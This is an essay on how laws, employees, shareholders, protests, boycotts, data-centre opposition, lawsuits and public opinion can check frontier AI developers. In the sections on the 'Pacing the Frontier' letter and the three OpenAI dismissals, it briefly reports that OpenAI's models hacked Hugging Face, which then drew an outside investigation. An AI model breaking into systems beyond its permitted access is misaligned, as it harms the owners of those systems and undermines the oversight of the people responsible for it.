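Suppose an American company with $50 billion in revenue finishes training a model. On 1 March its testers find that the model can substantially help a biology student design a weapon that could kill thousands. The company had planned to release the model on 1 April.

California's SB 53 does not require the company to act on 1 March, and there is no incident to report because nobody has been hurt. The company has to follow its own safety framework, which may require it to add safeguards or wait. But it can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state will receive a summary of any risks the company has assessed from internal use, perhaps some weeks later. If the company releases the model on 1 April, it must publish a summary of what it found. The release would be legal even under a lenient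 framework, provided the company follows that framework and does not lie about the danger.

The EU AI Act requires more. The company should have told the Commission about the model within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the law's computing threshold, which could have been during training. Before selling it in Europe, the company has to assess the weapon risk and reduce it, for example by blocking dangerous answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a voluntary code under which they report on a model's risks by the time of release and go ahead only if those risks are acceptable by criteria they set themselves. If the Commission disagrees, it can test the model and order the company to withdraw it. But the company does not need permission before release, so the model may already have been on sale for weeks by then. The company could also release it only outside Europe.

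The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company to test the model before its own staff used it, so they would probably learn about the weapon risk in March or even find it first. The model would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The company might still meet the standards by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model or by offering the full version only to approved laboratories. It would face civil penalties if it broke the rules.

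Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin around January 2029. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before anyone can meet them. Congress could shorten the delay by phasing the duties in, starting by requiring the few largest developers to give evaluators access.

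The secretary's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that can design weapons and is a month from release might qualify, but until the evaluators arrived, the secretary would know about it only if the company, or someone who worked there, told the government.

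## What can employees and investors do?

Employees of a frontier developer usually know about a dangerous model long before a regulator does, and the company can't build the next one without them. They can influence the company by revealing what they know or refusing to work. Investors provide the money for chips and data centres, and they can vote at the annual meeting if the company's shares trade publicly.

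OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. They shared one simple demand and had job offers from Microsoft. Employees who want a company to slow down rarely have either advantage. Their skills may also become less scarce as AI does more of their work. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

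### Google's drone contract

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. The following spring, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

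The employees won without a vote or a law, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2025 Google replaced its pledge with a general commitment to develop AI "responsibly" and within the law (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). In 2024 it had fired employees for protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

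Staff tried again in early 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Some staff at Google DeepMind in London responded by trying to form a union. A union agreement might last longer than the 2018 pledge, because Google could not rewrite it alone.

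### The right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists published them, and Altman apologised.

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of them, a former OpenAI engineer, reproduced it in his evidence to the US Senate (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

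1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that someone had earned.
2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

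The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, since some of its secrets could be dangerous if made public. The letter partly addresses this risk by providing that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee at the time, so it was hardly independent of him. Senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether the company itself followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on suppliers.

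### When the danger is legal

American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer broke the law. An employee who tells the financial regulator that her company lied to its investors can sue if the company fires her for it. But a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The "Right to Warn" letter said that ordinary protections are of little use to employees who want to warn about risks that are not yet regulated.

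California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. However, late amendments limited these protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

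If a company fired a safety tester for telling the attorney general that the model in the earlier example could help a biology student design a weapon, she could sue. A sales engineer who came across the same test results and reported them would probably not have this protection, and neither would the tester if she went to a newspaper. SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power to block the model's release, so even a protected warning might not stop it.

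The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people nationwide who warn about serious dangers from AI. Such a law would be much more useful if officials also had the power to block dangerous models, because they could then act on the warnings they received.

### A letter the chief executive signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI might soon automate AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress.

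The staff wanted a way to verify that every company was slowing down together, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their statement did not ask any company to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces a count that suggests about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

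Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, so its staff were not forcing it to change its position. The letter was more useful to people outside the companies, as evidence that many of the people building AI wanted a way to slow it down.

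Some critics wanted a stronger statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called it "softpedaling" and complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed with one another.

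Within a week, Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and by December a draft House bill would have let officials limit the growth of AI capabilities. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because the hacking incidents also added pressure for these steps. The letter did not persuade President Trump, who called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax less than seven weeks after it was released.

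### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety. Eight days later, they gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

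Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced AI could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

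OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. A company needs to protect some secrets, even from a friendly evaluator, and someone doing valuable safety work can still break a reasonable rule. But outsiders can't judge whether this happened, because OpenAI has not explained what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke by sharing it.

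The three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged their colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because people who don't know what is forbidden may say nothing. SB 53 would not reassure them much, since it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. OpenAI could help by publishing clear rules for talking to evaluators and letting an independent person review the dismissals.

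### How a shareholder resolution works

A shareholder in an American public company can propose a resolution for the annual meeting after owning as little as $2,000 of its shares for three years. The company prints the proposal in a document called a proxy statement, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it, and the shareholders vote.

A vote on a shareholder proposal is usually advisory because American company law gives directors the job of running the business. A company may exclude a proposal that tries to give the directors orders, so shareholders generally phrase their proposals as requests. The directors can ignore a request even if it wins a majority, though shareholders might then vote against them at the next election.

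Some investors have still got results this way. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that campaigns helped persuade Netflix to make its directors stand for election every year and prompted FedEx to review executive severance pay. These changes cost much less than delaying an AI model would.

Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to review most exclusions, but it largely stopped for the 2026 season. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

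### Alphabet's Proposal 11

In June 2026, shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, voted on whether it should report on the risks from gaps in its oversight of customer data. Under Proposal 11, the report would cover how those gaps could let governments use Google's products for "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting". The proposal cited Project Nimbus as an example. Alphabet (2026) opposed it, saying its safeguards and published reports were already adequate.

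Zevin Asset Management led a coalition of more than 40 investors that supported the proposal. Together, the investors managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, roughly 0.05% of the company's $4.4 trillion value. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens urged shareholders to vote no, arguing that the proposal singled out Israel.

The coalition gained a much larger ally in Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. According to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NORGES BANK's holdings in ALPHABET INC*, Norges Bank held 97.6 million voting shares at the end of 2025, worth $30.5 billion. Those shares carried only about 0.7% of the votes.

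Proposal 11 received 6.01% support. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, which the founders and other insiders hold, carry ten. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) calculates that Class B shares make up 6.9% of the company but have 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes between them, so they can defeat any proposal. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which carry no votes.

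Assuming every Class B vote went against Proposal 11, about 18.5% of the other votes supported it, so it would have failed even without the founders' extra votes. Those extra votes did defeat a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote, which received 31.1% of all votes but an estimated 96% of those outside Class B.

### Falling support

Investors have filed more AI-related shareholder proposals since 2022, but average support for them has fallen. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* summarises a review by ISS, a proxy adviser, which advises investors on how to vote. The review found that the number of AI-related proposals held up in 2025, while the total number of environmental and social proposals dropped sharply. Average support for AI-related proposals mostly fell less steeply than support for environmental and social proposals in general.

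Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, found that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the three companies that receive most AI proposals, fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta keep these averages low but can't easily explain the fall, because the founders had those votes in all three years. Raimonde gives a more likely reason, which is that large investment firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard have pulled back from environmental and social proposals amid a political backlash.

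Most of these resolutions have little to do with catastrophe. The topics in the ISS review include child safety, misinformation, water use and weapons, but not the pace of AI development. The closest proposal at Alphabet in 2026 was for the board's audit committee to oversee AI risks, especially risks to human rights. It received 3.7% of the vote. Norges Bank voted against it because it saw no significant gap in how Alphabet managed or reported the risk (NBIM).

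This proposal can't have caused Alphabet to create a risk committee in October 2025, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the committee was a partial success for the proposal. The sponsors wrote the proposal in response to that month's changes, and they complain in it that Alphabet also removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties.

### Would they rather go faster?

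Many employees of AI companies own shares or hope to, so they, like investors, may lose money if delaying a technology makes the company less valuable. For example, many of the OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return were hoping to sell shares soon.

Some employees have acted against their financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The July 2026 letter is weaker evidence of this, because signing it required little sacrifice and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put any one of them behind its competitors. Still, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, three months before their company filed to sell shares to the public.

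Investors who own shares in thousands of companies, such as large pension funds, have a financial reason to care whether one company harms the rest of the economy. Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in an AI company. If that company doubles in value but causes a disaster that makes everything else fall by 4%, the fund loses money. So far, though, large pension funds have put little pressure on AI companies over catastrophic risk.

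Employees and investors could start by asking each company who can halt a training run, and whether that person has ever done so. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can outvote other shareholders, and Anthropic's founders will be able to do the same on most questions after its share sale. Investors would have more influence before they invest, since a developer that needs billions of dollars for its next data centre may accept conditions it would reject at an annual meeting. But one investor's condition would achieve little if another investor offered the same money without it.

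## What can protests, boycotts, local opposition and lawsuits achieve?

People who don't work for an AI company or own its shares can still make a dangerous project harder to carry out. They can raise the company's costs, damage its reputation, or withhold something it needs. In the 1980s, for example, Suffolk County in New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham nuclear plant, and the owner gave up the finished plant without ever running it commercially. Outsiders can also get a government to intervene with powers they lack.

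A campaign may attract attention without winning a concession, or win one that leaves the company's plans unchanged. When a technology is potentially catastrophic, the most important question is whether the campaign changes what the company builds or when it builds it.

### When do companies give in?

Researchers looked at 342 protests against American companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared how each company's shares moved with what they would have expected from the shares' usual relationship to the market. Over the 26 trading days around a protest, the shares fell about 1% more than expected, or 0.4% when the researchers excluded protests that coincided with other important company news. Most of those 26 days came before the protest, so some companies may have attracted protests because they were already in trouble. But the shares also fell by about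 0.3% in the last two of those days, just before and during the protest.

The number of protesters made no clear difference, but press coverage did. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of about 0.1%. Protests about workers or consumers did the most damage. Companies that were already often in the news suffered less, perhaps because investors learned little new from the protests. This is discouraging for people protesting about AI catastrophe, since frontier developers are in the news every day.

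Boycotts also seem to work mainly through publicity. Brayden King, who studies social movements, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott hardly affects sales, partly because people who denounce a company often keep buying from it. His study of 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005, described in Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), found that about a quarter won a concession. All 133 had been covered by a national newspaper, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably much lower. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

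Campaigners disagree about whether groups with extreme tactics help or harm moderate ones. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked nearly 2,800 people about animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderate one seemed less radical by comparison. After Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in 2022, a British survey found that people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Other experiments suggest that extreme protests reduce support for the protesters, so a radical group may help its allies while harming itself. Radical AI groups may not help moderate ones in this way if the public can't yet tell them apart.

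### What have AI campaigns won?

| Campaign | Attention | Concession | Effect on what companies build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | More than 100,000 signatures | None known | None known |
| San Francisco march | Hundreds of marchers, local news | None known | None known |
| ChatGPT boycott | A sudden rise in people deleting the app | OpenAI changed a Pentagon contract | None known |
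| Opposition to data centres | Hundreds of local groups | Developers offer better terms | Many projects cancelled or delayed, at least one moved |
| OpenAI restructuring | Open letters and national news | The nonprofit kept formal control | None known |
| Lawsuits over harm | National news | Settlements | New protections for children |

### Statements, hunger strikes and marches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

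The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

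No frontier developer agreed to the ban. But in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar prohibition in Congress, and the statement may have made that easier by showing that the idea had support from both left and right. Signing a statement takes little effort, though, so a legislator learns less from 100,000 signatures than from 100,000 votes.

In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. One of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its rivals did too. Hassabis said roughly this in an interview four months later. It is unclear whether the strike influenced him, and his answer did not require DeepMind to change anything as long as its rivals kept going.

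On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*). One banner read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". A rally in the city that September drew only about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). By comparison, nearly a million people joined the nuclear freeze rally in 1982. There is no sign that the July march influenced Anthropic's decision to pause some training in the summer of 2026.

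### The ChatGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026. It objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a large donation to a political group that supports Trump, and that immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after the government had turned against Anthropic. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT from their phones almost quadrupled in a day.

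Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added wording to the contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans. This was a real concession, but the boycott was only part of the pressure, since OpenAI's own staff and the press were also criticising the deal.

The organisers claimed more than a million participants, including people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign online. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the time, so even a million departures would have been about 0.1% of users. Many people switched to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. That rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but moving customers from one frontier developer to another does not slow AI development. To slow it, a boycott would have to reduce total spending on frontier AI,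 which is much harder when the products are useful.

### Local opposition to data centres

Residents have had more effect on data centres, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI. A developer often needs a council or county board to rezone the land or grant a permit, usually after a public hearing. It also needs a lot of electricity, which may require new power lines and more approvals. Residents can press officials to refuse any of these approvals, and can sue if officials break their own rules. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

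Opposition to data centres spread quickly in 2026. American communities passed 173 moratoriums on them in June, up from 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports that the research project Data Center Watch had found 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and New York introduced a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that dozens of communities voted on restrictions in November. By an early count, voters backed a ban or pause in 38 of 41 measures.

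Estimates of the damage to developers vary. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch found 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the next three months. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations after sustained local opposition, and puts them at $130 billion between July and September. For the same three months, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion, and Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects, up from 7 a year earlier. The trackers use different definitions, and many developers never disclose how much they plan to spend.

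Heatmap News found that developers eventually cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. Yet Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that those bans have held up only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. These findings can both be right because many places adopt a ban before anyone has proposed a data centre there. A contested project is more likely to fail because officials refuse to rezone the land or the developer gives up than because of a ban. *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026) reports, for instance, that opposition in a strongly Republican county in North Carolina stalled a data centre planned for 1,845 acres.

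Some data center cancellations have causes other than local opposition. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) notes that shortages of power and other constraints delay more projects than moratoriums do. Investors were also losing confidence. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it. A developer that already has doubts about a project might cancel it after a protest it would otherwise have fought.

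### Does the building just move elsewhere?

Local opposition to a data centre sometimes pushes it elsewhere. In May 2026 the planning commission in Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6–1 against a data centre on city land. The federal government approved one on public land nearby in June, and the developer withdrew its application to the city in July. Kump (2026) uses this case in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* to argue that data centres are moving to places where residents cannot refuse them. West Virginia, for example, has exempted certain large data centres from local rules on zoning and noise. Other data centres are going to poor areas that want the money, such as Richland Parish in Louisiana, where Meta is building a campus that will cost more than $50 billion.

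These examples show that a project can escape local opposition, but not how often that happens. Moving takes time, and developers have fewer and fewer easy places to go. *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that even in Texas, which had welcomed the industry, developers now have to seek permission from communities.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this could slow AI. Suppose that the industry's computing capacity doubles every year, and that local opposition always keeps it 10% lower than it would otherwise be. The delay t, in years, before the industry reaches any given capacity is the time it takes to make up that 10%:

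0.9 × 2^t = 1

This gives t = 0.15, a delay of about eight weeks. If opposition kept capacity 50% lower, the delay would be a year. The most dangerous models would probably be delayed less, because a company short of chips can shift them from serving customers to training.

Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land, so a developer can satisfy them without making AI any safer. OpenAI now promises to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to sign no secret deals with local officials, according to Kump. These terms are good for the neighbours but place no limits on the models the company trains there. A county board also has no way to judge whether a model is dangerous. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, are right that stopping construction cannot replace rules for the companies themselves.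 Stopping construction may still help campaigners get such rules, because a company that fears losing its building permits has more reason to bargain.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have taken control of its business away from its nonprofit. Former employees, AI researchers and dozens of California charities objected. They argued mainly that the nonprofit was legally bound by its promise to serve humanity. State attorneys general have a duty to hold charities to their purpose, and OpenAI had to deal with two of them because it was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware.

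In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and that it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and the two attorneys general. That October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on several conditions. In decisions about safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' interests. The head of the nonprofit's safety committee may not sit on the business's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

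This is probably the most that outsiders have won from a frontier developer on who decides. They succeeded because two officials could have taken OpenAI to court, and because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars in investment from SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. The campaigners cannot take all the credit, since Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan before most of the open letters appeared.

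The campaigners also lost a lot. OpenAI removed the limit on how much its investors could earn, and the agreement does not require the company to delay or change any model. The agreement's value will depend on whether the safety committee is willing to stop a release that the company badly wants.

### Suing over harm

Lawsuits probably made two chatbot companies add protections for minors sooner, although legislators and journalists were also pressing them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That November, with several other families also suing, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. OpenAI introduced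 parental controls about a month after the parents of another teenager sued it in August 2025.

A company can also settle a lawsuit for a large sum and continue much as before. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any of its models. The judge had already ruled that training AI on books could be legal, so the case mainly gave companies a reason to get their books lawfully.

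Lawsuits are much less useful against a catastrophe that has not happened. To sue in an American federal court, people generally have to show that they have suffered an injury or are about to. Someone who fears that next year's model will help a terrorist would struggle to show that. Lawsuits can also push companies to go faster, as in the case that accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

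Even a lawsuit that fails can reveal useful information, because each side can demand documents from the other. Regulators and journalists may then learn about risks that the company had not disclosed.

### How companies fight back

Companies can also use the courts against their critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to stop its restructuring, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Calvin said that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was supporting.

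OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. That is a fair question to ask a group that has joined a lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state law. A subpoena can also harm a critic that has nothing to hide. OpenAI can easily afford months of legal work, but a nonprofit with three employees may have to stop campaigning to respond to the subpoena.

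Companies also lobby against regulation. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Publicity can weaken this influence, since companies that face boycotts give less money to politicians, and politicians return a larger share of what they are given.

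Data centre developers have also tried to win people over. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that they have begun to win some of their fights. But money may not be enough. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired.

### Does pressure punish the wrong companies?

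Protesters have a reason to choose the company most likely to listen. King found that boycotts of widely admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies that were not ranked among admired firms. He advises admired companies to concede early, while others may do better to wait until the public loses interest. A company that gives in may also attract more demands. For instance, one that sets up a committee to handle social issues tends to become more open to the next group of activists.

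In AI, protests could slow down the more careful companies and leave the others alone. The hunger strikers chose Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders talk a lot about safety, and the July march did not go to Meta or xAI. If Anthropic stopped training in response while its rivals continued, the protesters might have helped a less careful company take the lead.

Campaigners can reduce this problem by choosing demands that do not depend on one company's goodwill. Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop only if its rivals stopped too, which would not have put it at a disadvantage. A limit on data centres affects every company that wants to build in the same place, and a national law affects all of a country's developers. Pressure on a single company makes more sense when the demand, such as letting outside evaluators publish their findings, would put it at little disadvantage to its rivals.

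## What does the public want, and how could it decide?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under outside rules, but very few choose a candidate on that basis. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that the research centre AP-NORC ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

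Outside checks are even more popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Austin, this support held "even if it slows down AI development". Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

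People in Britain seem to feel much the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That question was about using AI, though, not developing it.

### Why the numbers differ

Polls taken close together can give quite different results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC put the figure at 64% of adults later that month. The two polls covered different groups, and a lot of AI news came out between them.

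Support also depends on how the question is worded. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured "regulating AI" in March, far fewer than the 86% who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards. Some people probably like standards but dislike the word "regulation". In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would be likely to refuse an off switch unless the question mentioned its drawbacks.

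The Wall Street Journal's 63% is the figure most relevant to whether development should proceed, but it is hard to interpret. The proposal combined a pause in AI development with a pause in building data centres, so someone who only objected to a nearby data centre might have said yes. The pause was also more popular than immediate regulation, which is odd because the government would need some kind of regulation to enforce it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These two findings are compatible if people want better chatbots but not superintelligence.

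A poll also can't show what people had in mind. One person may think a pause would switch off ChatGPT, while another thinks it would only stop companies from training new models. They may also be worried about different dangers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone with that worry might be satisfied with rules against misuse.

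Some people may object to AI even if it works as intended, and better safety testing would not satisfy them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

To find out how much risk people would accept, a poll would have to name a chance of disaster and a benefit, for example by asking whether they would accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe in return for a cure for most cancers. None of these questions did so. The answers show that most people want more control over AI companies, but not what they would give up to get it or whom they would trust with it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

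### The 2026 midterms

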